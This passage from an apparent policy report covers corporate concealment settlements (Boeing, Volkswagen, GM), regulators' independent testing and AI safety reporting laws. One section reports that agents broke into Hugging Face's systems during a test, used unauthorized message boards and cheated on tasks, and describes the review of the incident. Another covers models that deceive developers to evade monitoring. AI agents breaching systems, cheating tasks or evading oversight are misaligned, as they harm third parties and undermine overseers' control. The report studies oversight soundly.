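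The employee's legal position is stronger if the company has also made public statements about the model's risks. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a public claim that the model posed little danger could give any employee reasonable cause to suspect a violation. The hardest case is a document that does not itself show danger, such as a memo saying that the tests were too weak to support the company's conclusions. CAISI would want to read the memo, but an employee could struggle to present it as evidence of a substantial danger under any of these laws.

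Lawmakers could close most of this gap by protecting employees who confidentially report any safety test or internal risk judgment on a frontier model to a designated agency, whatever the test or judgment found. The car workers' statute already does something similar for information about defects. An employee would then only need to know that the document exists, and the agency could judge how much it matters.

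## Settling a concealment case

The companies in the five main concealment cases all settled with prosecutors without going to trial, but the terms varied widely. Volkswagen has three felony convictions, while Boeing has none after a case that lasted more than five years.

### What prosecutors weigh

Prosecutors first consider how well they could prove the case. Under the Justice Department's principles, they should bring charges only if they expect the admissible evidence to secure a conviction. A jury may still acquit, as Forkner's did, and a settlement removes that risk. It also lets the company avoid a public trial in which its engineers would have to explain their emails.

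Prosecutors then consider how the company behaved once it was under suspicion. Volkswagen received a smaller fine for cooperating, despite the deleted files. The Justice Department said in 2021 that Boeing began cooperating only after the first six months of the investigation.

Prosecutors must also consider the harm a conviction would do to people who took no part in the crime, such as workers, shareholders and customers. The usual warning is Arthur Andersen, which had about 28,000 American employees and stopped auditing public companies after its conviction in 2002. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. However, law firms and prosecutors may have drawn too broad a lesson from the case. Gabriel Markoff, in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of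 a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. An audit firm depends on its license and reputation in a way that a manufacturer doesn't, and Volkswagen still sells millions of cars a year. Boeing faced a greater risk because a conviction can exclude a company from government contracts and Boeing is one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers, although agencies can make exceptions.

Judges have less power over more lenient settlements. A judge can reject a plea agreement but has almost no power over the terms of a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), and a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) usually never reaches a judge.

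### Credit for coming forward

In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced its first policy on corporate self-disclosure for the whole department. It covers all corporate crimes except some antitrust offenses and replaces the separate policies of the department's divisions and local U.S. attorneys. A summary by a law firm, Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, describes three possible results:

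1. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily disclosed its misconduct to them, cooperated fully, put things right promptly and has no aggravating circumstances against it.
2. A company that misses the first result only because its good-faith report did not count as voluntary, or because of aggravating circumstances, will normally receive an NPA. The agreement will last less than three years, with no monitor and a fine 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the sentencing range.
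3. For every other company, prosecutors choose the form of the settlement. They can still take up to 50 percent off the fine, according to Jones Day's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement Policy With Broader Reach* (2026).

A company that has deceived a regulator could easily misjudge these rules, because telling only the regulator generally does not count. A carmaker that corrected a false report it had made to NHTSA might earn some credit for cooperation, but to qualify for the first result it would also have to tell prosecutors about the deception.

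The policy also gives a company a reason to act on internal complaints. If an employee reports misconduct both internally and to the government, the company can still qualify by reporting it to prosecutors as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 120 days at most.

The financial reward for coming forward may be small. Boeing's sentencing range ran from $243.6 million to $487.2 million. Under the new policy, a company with the same range could pay between $60.9 million and $121.8 million if it reported itself but had aggravating circumstances. A company that never came forward but cooperated fully could also reduce its fine to $121.8 million, though it could not count on an NPA or on avoiding a monitor. Promising a company that it will avoid a monitor is odd in a safety case, because prosecutors could treat deaths as an aggravating circumstance and would then have to settle without a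 monitor in the cases where the public has most reason to want one.

### Boeing's first agreement

Under the DPA of January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the families of the 346 people killed in the two crashes. The penalty, the only part that went to the government, was less than a tenth of the total. Boeing also promised to build a compliance program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. The Department did not require a monitor, partly because it concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive.

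Prosecutors had not consulted the families. When a representative of some of the families contacted the Department in February 2020, the Department said that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. It later apologized for "a regrettable and inadvertent internal miscommunication", according to the Fifth Circuit's 2026 opinion in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*. The Department had also assumed that the dead were not legally victims of the crime, presumably because Boeing had deceived the FAA and not the passengers.

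In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor, who was handling the case in Fort Worth, Texas, ruled that the families were victims under the Crime Victims' Rights Act, which protects anyone "directly and proximately harmed" by a federal crime. He reasoned that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that would have prevented the crashes. He therefore found that the Justice Department had violated the families' right to confer with prosecutors.

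The ruling did not change the agreement. O'Connor decided in February 2023 that he had no authority to rewrite it, and the Fifth Circuit agreed that December. The appeals court called the families' request for a remedy premature because the judge could still protect their rights later in the case.

### The breach and the rejected plea

On January 5, 2024, two days before the DPA's term ended, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The Department had six months after the end of the term to decide whether Boeing had kept its promises, and in May it declared a breach. Boeing said it had honored the agreement.

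The Department of Justice's reasons for finding the breach, attached to its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), concern factory records rather than a new plot to deceive the FAA. Before Boeing delivers an airliner, an employee certifies to the FAA that it is airworthy, relying on records in which mechanics and inspectors "stamp" each completed step. Boeing had received hundreds of internal reports that staff were breaking the stamping rules. It responded with training but did too little to test whether the training worked. In April 2024 it told prosecutors that employees at its South Carolina plant had stamped steps as complete when they were not. Staff had also removed parts without recording it, so nobody could be sure that the parts had gone back in correctly. Boeing's compliance office, created in 2020, had not been involved enough in fixing the problem with removed parts.

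This was a strict reading of the agreement. The original crime involved two pilots and a training report, while the breach concerned production lines that neither pilot had worked on. But Boeing had promised a compliance program covering all its operations, and inaccurate build records can lead an honest employee to give the FAA a false certificate.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original charge. The deal would have required Boeing to pay up to another $243.6 million, invest $455 million in compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor for three years, according to ch-aviation's *US court rejects Boeing DOJ plea deal on DEI grounds*.

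O'Connor rejected the deal that December for two reasons. He objected that the Department's diversity policy would make race a factor in choosing the monitor, and wrote that the public had to be confident the choice would be based only on competence, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2024). He also objected that the agreement gave him almost no role in choosing or supervising the monitor, which he said would undermine public confidence, according to OPB's *Court rejects Boeing plea deal stemming from 737 Max crashes* (2024). Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice.

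In Bloomberg Law's *Judge Didn't Need to Cite DEI to Reject Boeing Deal, Experts Say* (2024), law professors said the judge had gone further than he needed to on race. His second reason was stronger. According to Legal Dive, Todd Haugh, who teaches business law at Indiana University, pointed out that a monitor appointed on these terms could not turn to the court if Boeing ignored its advice.

### The non-prosecution agreement

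The judge then set a date for trial, but the case never got there. On May 29, 2025, the Department and Boeing signed an NPA with three financial components:

- A criminal penalty of $487.2 million, the maximum the Department believed the law allowed. Boeing had paid half of it in 2021, so it owed another $243.6 million.
- A further $444.5 million for the families, divided equally among the 346 victims' estates, or about $1.28 million each.
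- At least $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, quality and safety programs, counting money spent since July 2024.

News reports put the settlement's value at $1.1 billion, but that includes money Boeing spends on itself, which it had already agreed to in the failed plea deal. The company had to pay about $688 million to others.

The agreement also replaced the monitor with a compliance consultant, chosen by Boeing, who reports to prosecutors for two years. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a business-friendly legal group, commented that, short of prosecutors declining to act, a non-prosecution agreement is "as good as it gets" for a company, especially one already charged.

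Because the charge was still pending, prosecutors needed the judge's permission to drop it. Lawyers for the families who objected argued that the consultant was no substitute for a monitor, that the fine was below the maximum, and that Boeing was in effect buying its way out of a conviction. They also claimed that it was too late to bring the charge again if Boeing broke the new agreement. The Justice Department replied that the deal secured "meaningful accountability" and finality, while a trial might end in an acquittal and no further punishment. It also said Boeing had made real progress on compliance.

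The families were divided over the settlement. *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge* (Yamat and Stengle, 2025) reported that the Department counted the families of 110 victims as supporting a settlement or not opposing it, while nearly 100 families opposed the deal. *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* (San Mateo Daily Journal) reported that Boeing's lawyer, Paul Clement, later told the appeals court that more than 60 families had "affirmatively supported" it and that the company had taken extraordinary steps to improve its processes.

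O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, though he agreed with much of the families' case. He wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). A year earlier the government had insisted that Boeing could not reform without a monitor, but now it trusted the company to pick its own consultant. O'Connor called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. Forkner's acquittal did not change O'Connor's mind, because the pilot's main defense was that Boeing had made him a scapegoat for wider failures.

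The judge's argument is more persuasive, because the DPA barred Boeing from contradicting its own admissions and so left it little to tell a jury. But under the Fifth Circuit's precedents, he could refuse a dismissal only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith or failed to give real reasons, and making a poor decision does not count as bad faith. Refusing would also have achieved little, because the Department had agreed in the NPA not to prosecute even if he did.

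### The appeals

The families went back to the Fifth Circuit, which ruled against them on March 31, 2026. The court held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had already ended it. It found that prosecutors had properly conferred with the families about the NPA on a video call two weeks before signing it. Prosecutors could still revive the charge after a breach because it had been pending when the parties signed. The court said it had no power under the victims' rights law to review the dismissal itself.

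Paul Cassell, the law professor who represented the families, called the result a "bait-and-switch" in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*. The same court had ruled in 2023 that the families were too early, and now ruled that they were too late. His complaint about the outcome is fair, even if each ruling is defensible by itself. A judge found that the Department had broken the law in 2021, but no court ever gave the families a remedy.

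The families asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would let companies exploit a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused on May 22 and issued an amended opinion with the same result. Its judgment formally took effect on June 18, according to the Justice Department. The Department could not release money from the new victims' fund before a final dismissal. After the appeals failed, AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* reported that payments were about to start.

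### Boeing, Volkswagen and General Motors compared

| Settlement | Conviction | Criminal payment | Outside oversight | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors DPA (2015) | No | $900 million | Independent monitor | 3 years | Charges dismissed in 2018 |
| Volkswagen plea (2017) | Yes, three felonies | $2.8 billion | Independent monitor | 3 years of probation | Monitor's term ended in 2020 |
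| Boeing DPA (2021) | No | $243.6 million | None | 3 years | Breach declared in 2024 |
| Boeing plea deal (2024) | Yes, if accepted | Up to $487.2 million, half already paid | Independent monitor | 3 years | Rejected by the judge |
| Boeing NPA (2025) | No | $487.2 million, half already paid | Consultant chosen by Boeing | 2 years, can be extended by 1 | Still running; charge dismissed |

In these cases, prosecutors seem to have responded more to how far up the wrongdoing went, and to what the company did afterwards, than to the harm caused. Only Volkswagen was convicted, although Boeing's deception was linked to 346 deaths and GM's defect to at least 15. Volkswagen's supervisors had approved the fraud and its staff had destroyed evidence, whereas GM had investigated itself quickly, shared the results and set up a compensation fund for victims.

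Boeing's case was the only one without any outside oversight and the only one that ended in a breach. This suggests that a monitor might have helped, but one appointed to look at Boeing's dealings with the FAA might never have examined the stamping of factory records.

### Whether these agreements work

Nobody has shown convincingly that DPAs and NPAs reduce repeat offending. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures of whether the agreements helped combat corporate crime. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said in 2021 that 10 to 20 percent of recent significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Department before.

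This range is hard to interpret. A company with 150,000 employees has more chances to break the law than one with 500, so large companies would reappear even if the agreements worked well. The agreements also make companies report new misconduct, which can make them look worse than companies that nobody is watching. Prosecutors choose who gets an agreement, so a simple comparison with convicted companies would partly reflect how they choose.

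Monaco's figure could also omit related cases. GM's charges were dismissed in 2018, and five years later its subsidiary Cruise sent an incomplete crash report to NHTSA, the regulator GM had misled. Cruise had its own managers, so this does not prove that GM's agreement failed, but GM would appear to be a success in a count of repeat defendants by name.

It is harder still to tell whether a settlement deters other companies, since nobody knows how much corporate crime there is. Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin, in *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (2021), used banks' reports of suspicious transactions, consumer complaints and whistleblower tips to the SEC as rough proxies for it. All three had risen over the previous decade, but the SEC had started paying for tips in that time, so more tips need not mean more crime.

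Monitors' reports might provide better evidence, but the Department usually keeps them confidential. In 2017, a federal appeals court refused to release one on the bank HSBC. Researchers would also have only a handful of safety cases to study, too few for statistical analysis.

Prosecutors can make an agreement more credible by acting when a company breaks it. In 2023 the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson pleaded guilty after violating the cooperation and disclosure terms of a 2019 deferred prosecution agreement over bribery. Boeing's breach led to a larger payment but no conviction, so other companies may conclude that they can afford a second failure.

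### What the admissions prove

A settlement provides strong evidence of what a company did. In its non-prosecution agreement, Boeing accepted that the statement of facts established the conspiracy beyond a reasonable doubt. Volkswagen's plea is stronger evidence because a judge accepted it and convicted the company. Under its deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing was still able to plead not guilty in January 2023, two years after admitting the facts.

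But the two sides write the statement of facts together, and they can leave out what neither wants to argue about. Boeing's statement describes two employees in detail but includes little about who else knew. Outsiders also need to check which parts the company has accepted. Boeing agreed that the description of its breach represented only the Department's views, so the findings about factory records are accusations that no court has tested.

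Civil lawsuits have not filled the gap. Boeing accepted responsibility in the case over Samya Stumo, who died in Ethiopia aged 24, so a Chicago jury decided only the damages, which it set at nearly $50 million. In an interview with Democracy Now, republished in French by Fraternité as *Le jury accorde 50 millions de dollars à la famille d'une femme*, her mother, Nadia Milleron, said Boeing's acceptance of responsibility had kept the family from finding out who at the company was to blame. O'Connor's 2022 ruling is a partial exception. He found, over the Department's objection, that the deception had caused the deaths, but he applied a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial requires.

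The settlements establish even less about the limits of a duty of candor. No court decided whether Boeing's pilots would have committed a crime by merely staying silent, or whether it mattered that other FAA officials knew the truth. GM's agreement was based on the premise that the five-day reporting rule could support a concealment charge. GM had no reason to contest this once it had settled, so another carmaker still could.

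A settlement can create a new duty to disclose. During the NPA's term, Boeing must promptly tell prosecutors about any evidence or allegation that its staff have defrauded a regulator or an airline. When the term ends, its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the company has done so, and a knowingly false certificate would be a crime under § 1001. These terms bind only Boeing, but Congress had passed a general rule in December 2020, days before Boeing signed its first agreement. It required makers of large airliners to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without the pilot's input.

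## Checking a company's word independently

After a company deceives a regulator, the regulator can demand stricter promises, as prosecutors did with Boeing, or collect evidence that the company does not control. Car and aviation regulators have moved toward collecting such evidence. Governments are only starting to do this with AI, and most of the new checks let the developer choose its own inspector.

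### Testing cars on the road

Volkswagen's software depended on the emissions test being the same every time. On September 25, 2015, a week after accusing the company, the EPA told all carmakers that it might test their cars in any conditions a driver could reasonably meet. Officials declined to describe the new tests. In January 2017, after the expanded testing, the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of installing at least eight undisclosed pieces of emissions software in about 104,000 diesel Jeeps and Ram pickups. Its American arm pleaded guilty in 2022 and agreed to pay about $300 million. Later investigations led to civil penalties of $875 million for Daimler in 2020 and $1.675 billion for the engine maker Cummins in 2024.

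The main drawback was delay, since Fiat Chrysler's 2017 diesels did not get their certificates until July of that year. Unannounced tests also find cheating late. The Cummins case covered engines going back to the 2013 model year, so these tests seem to shorten a deception more reliably than they prevent one.

European governments learned that the problem went well beyond Volkswagen. Britain's transport department tested 37 popular diesel models and reported in April 2016 that none had a device like Volkswagen's. But on the road, the newer cars emitted on average more than six times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxide. Newly approved models have had to pass a test on public roads with portable measuring equipment since September 2017, and all new cars since September 2019. Researchers measuring exhaust at the roadside have found much lower emissions from diesels approved under the new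 test.

The portable equipment is less precise than a laboratory, so the European Union first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later up to 1.43 times. The test also applies only under certain conditions, such as a set range of air temperatures, which carmakers know in advance. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against software that weakened emissions controls below 15°C and above 33°C. Temperatures in Europe are outside that range for much of a normal year.

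Since September 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle. National authorities must also check cars already on sale, running one test for every 40,000 new registrations. Germany registers roughly 2.8 million vehicles a year, so it must run about 70 tests, of which only a fifth must concern emissions. The Commission announced no fines in the first four years. Carmakers still pay for the tests that approve their models and can choose which country's authority to apply to, so the authorities have a reason not to be the strictest.

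### Inspecting Boeing

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 strengthened both disclosure and inspection. An airliner's maker must describe to the FAA any system that can move the flight controls on its own. It must also report any later design change that would materially alter what it has submitted. Prosecutors had no such rule to cite against Boeing, which had widened the range of MCAS without telling the training group. The rule still depends on engineers recognizing that a change matters and on the FAA passing the information to the right office.

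The Act also limits delegated certification. The FAA may not delegate checks on a critical design feature until its own staff have reviewed the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. It must approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with them face civil penalties. Congress authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep expert staff for this work. Certification has also become slower. Two new versions of the 737 MAX ran years behind schedule, although a fault in the engine anti-icing system caused part of the delay.

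The expert panel that the Act created reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews and a review of over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety, and the documents contained little evidence of the commitment to safety that Boeing described. Congress had chosen the panel's questions, so Boeing could not steer it away from the topic of retaliation. The panel made 53 recommendations but had no power to enforce them.

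While the panel was finishing its work, a Boeing employee outside the delegated certification unit pressed a member of the unit to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, according to the FAA (2025). The unit member had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards. In September 2025 the agency proposed fines of $3,139,319, the most the law allowed, for this, for hundreds of quality violations at two factories and for presenting two unairworthy aircraft for certificates. Boeing took in about that much every 25 minutes in 2024, when its revenue was about $66.5 billion.

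Direct inspection gave the FAA more leverage over Boeing than the fine did. While the agency's inspectors issued every 737 MAX certificate, Boeing could not deliver an aircraft on its own word, though the work used up skilled staff. Before returning full authority to Boeing, the FAA took alternate weeks with the company in issuing certificates, which gave the agency a cleaner comparison than most regulators get. Boeing's staff knew whose week it was, but an airliner takes too long to build for them to have prepared much for it.

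### Who may inspect an AI developer

The AI checks that governments and companies have announced differ most in who picks the inspector and who learns the result.

| Check | Timing | Who picks the inspector | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission evaluation of a model | Possible since August 2026 | The Commission | The Commission |
| Illinois SB 315 audit | From January 2028 | The developer | The state and the public, with redactions |
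| California SB 813 assessment | Criteria for assessors due by January 2028 | The developer, if it wants one | No duty to publish findings about a model |
| California AB 1405 register of auditors | By January 2029 | The company that commissions the audit | That company |
| White House accord auditor | Due by December 31, 2026 | The developer | No announced duty to publish |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged in September 2026 | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |

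The Commission has the strongest power. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate Europe-wide risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power is only months old, so there is little evidence of how well it works. It applies to models on the European market, and probably would not cover a research model that a company uses only internally.

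American federal testing relies mostly on developers' cooperation with CAISI. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an executive order in June provided for a government review of powerful models before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the signed order cut this to 30 after industry objected. Thirty days may be enough to run established tests, but it leaves little time to find out whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

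Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "a self-described policy commitment". Under the engrossed bill, which predates the signed act (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor must see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, along with any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.

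The auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. But the audited section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor would have to compare what the company said with what it knew. The audit does not cover the separate section on incident reports. A developer may ban note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. These rules protect secrets but make it harder for an auditor to defend a finding that the developer disputes. The state receives the report with the developer's redactions.

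California has focused on the auditors. Under SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, a state agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires these organizations to report each year on their methods and funding, but not on their findings. The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier draft would have given developers of certified models a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Legislators dropped that presumption, and an audit is now only relevant evidence in a lawsuit. The change removed developers' main reason to volunteer for an audit, but also the danger that a certificate from a lenient auditor would protect a careless company.

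AB 1405, signed the same day, bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state AI law, starting in 2029. An earlier version would have kept auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final law forbids them only to seek or accept such a job during the audit. This difference matters because the field is small. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI and a third now works for the state's emergency services office. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, but a long ban on auditors joining companies they have audited could leave few qualified auditors.

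The White House accord has the earliest dates. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, while iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will therefore start work before there are agreed standards to audit against. A committee of each company's board will then review compliance, so the company or someone it pays will carry out every step.

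Evaluators embedded in a company could see more than a yearly auditor. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of stationing its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. These inspectors have a legal right of access, and the agency limits how long they can stay at one site so that they do not grow too close to the operator. The AI pledges include no such legal right, and a company can withdraw them. Even resident inspectors miss things, as they did at the Davis-Besse plant while acid was eating through the reactor lid.

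### How OpenAI set the scope of its own review

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings and the terms of their access in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

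OpenAI defined the review period as the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. By its own account, agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and the breach of its infrastructure continued after July 13. The review period therefore left out the weeks in which the company might have noticed a warning, and it ended before the company had regained control of its systems.

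The two sides also agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched ones METR had earlier proposed for any such investigation, including what instructions the agents had received and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehavior. This is a fair question, and the researchers found that many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. But the question shifts attention from the company's decisions to the test.

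The agreement excluded several other matters:

- whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern
- how it had arisen in training, and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate

A regulator would need answers to most of these questions to decide whether the company had been careless or had known of the danger and kept quiet. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local (2026) that "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it" remained an open question.

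OpenAI controlled much of the evidence too. The researchers could not search its systems directly or query the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved. Staff first gave them about 285 transcripts selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later almost 1,200 found through a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The researchers checked how complete the transcripts were by tracing 100 random messages back to their authors. They estimated that the agents included produced well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90 percent of it, because most had gaps. This is a good way to check a company's selection, but it could not reveal activity in the months that OpenAI had excluded.

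The researchers had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They warned that it made errors, might have misled them, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers were allowed to say whether important redactions remained unexplained, and they reported none beyond those noted in the text.

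OpenAI was more open than it had to be. It extended a planned two-day visit to six days, let the researchers question nine of its staff in depth and supplied about $400,000 worth of computing. METR and Redwood took no payment. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. On that view the review succeeded, and its account of the agents' behavior is far better evidence than a company statement would have been. However, people who never read the review's terms may take it as a judgment on OpenAI.

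One reader, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB, which investigates American air crashes, decides how far back to look, can subpoena records, and publishes its conclusions without the manufacturer's approval. But it relies on the manufacturer's engineers for technical help, and it cannot recover records that never existed. After the panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines jet in 2024, Boeing could find no paperwork on the panel's removal at the factory when NTSB investigators asked for it. An equivalent body for AI would depend just as heavily on developers keeping their transcripts.

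## What frontier AI developers must report to governments

Auditors and government testers usually start with what a developer gives them, so it matters what developers must report without being asked. As of December 2026, two laws require such reports from frontier AI developers, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The state laws mainly require developers to report harm that has already happened, while the European rules also require their own account of what their models could do.

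### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the heavier duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", and Counsel Stack's copy of the definitions lists four kinds:

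1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

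The second kind depends on the act's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth kind requires no harm. If an AI agent breaks into another company's network and copies its data without injuring anyone or doing damage on that scale, the developer has to report it only if the agent also deceived the developer. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, has called that a mistake.

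The gap was partly deliberate. One of the changes made to address opponents' concerns limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The act's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also counts damage to property when someone steals a model's weights, according to FindLaw.

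A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use.

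These rules could allow some of the problems in the older cases to recur. The act does not explain when a company has "discovered" an incident, so a developer could argue, as a carmaker might, that it had not yet decided whether one had occurred. The form requires much less information than the one Cruise had to complete. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report but does not have to, so an honest first report can remain wrong indefinitely.

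Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They are confidential and, like the incident reports, exempt from public records requests. The public will see only an annual report with anonymized totals, starting in 2027.

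The act doesn't define "assessment". A formal risk study of a model that engineers use to write the company's code would clearly qualify, but an estimate that a researcher posts in an internal chat might not. A developer must submit the summary only if an assessment exists, but large developers can't stop assessing, because each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses risks from internal use.

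The public learns about a model's dangers mainly when the company releases it. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires a large developer to publish a transparency report at or before release that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The report must therefore include, at least in summary, any dangerous-capability finding from an assessment under the company's framework. If the company never releases the model, the state would learn of such a finding only through the summaries on internal use.

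The same section prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban applies to statements made to anyone, including blog posts and interviews that § 1001 normally would not cover. The ban covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

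SB 53 exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". An honest but unreasonable estimate can therefore still be a violation, whereas honesty is enough to defeat a § 1001 charge. For example, suppose a company announces that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, although one of its own tests suggested that it could. Sincerely believing the announcement would not be enough to protect the company, but also having a sound reason for discounting the test might be.

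The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies the penalty only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals an incident or lies about its model breaks the law but faces no fine under that section. Legislators had already cut the maximum from $10 million and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million.

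### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. The act uses California's definitions almost word for word, including the four kinds of incident, and has the same ban on misleading statements and the same exception.

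New York's deadline is much shorter. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. California leaves open whether a company can postpone the deadline by delaying that determination, but New York's second trigger prevents this. Under such a rule, General Motors could not have waited for its vice presidents to vote before reporting. New York keeps the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

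New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from the California law in several other ways:

- A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its safety framework, where California asks only how it "approaches" them.
- The developer can change the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries only if the office agrees.
- A large developer must file a statement identifying its owners and contacts, renew it every two years and help pay for the office. It faces a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information.
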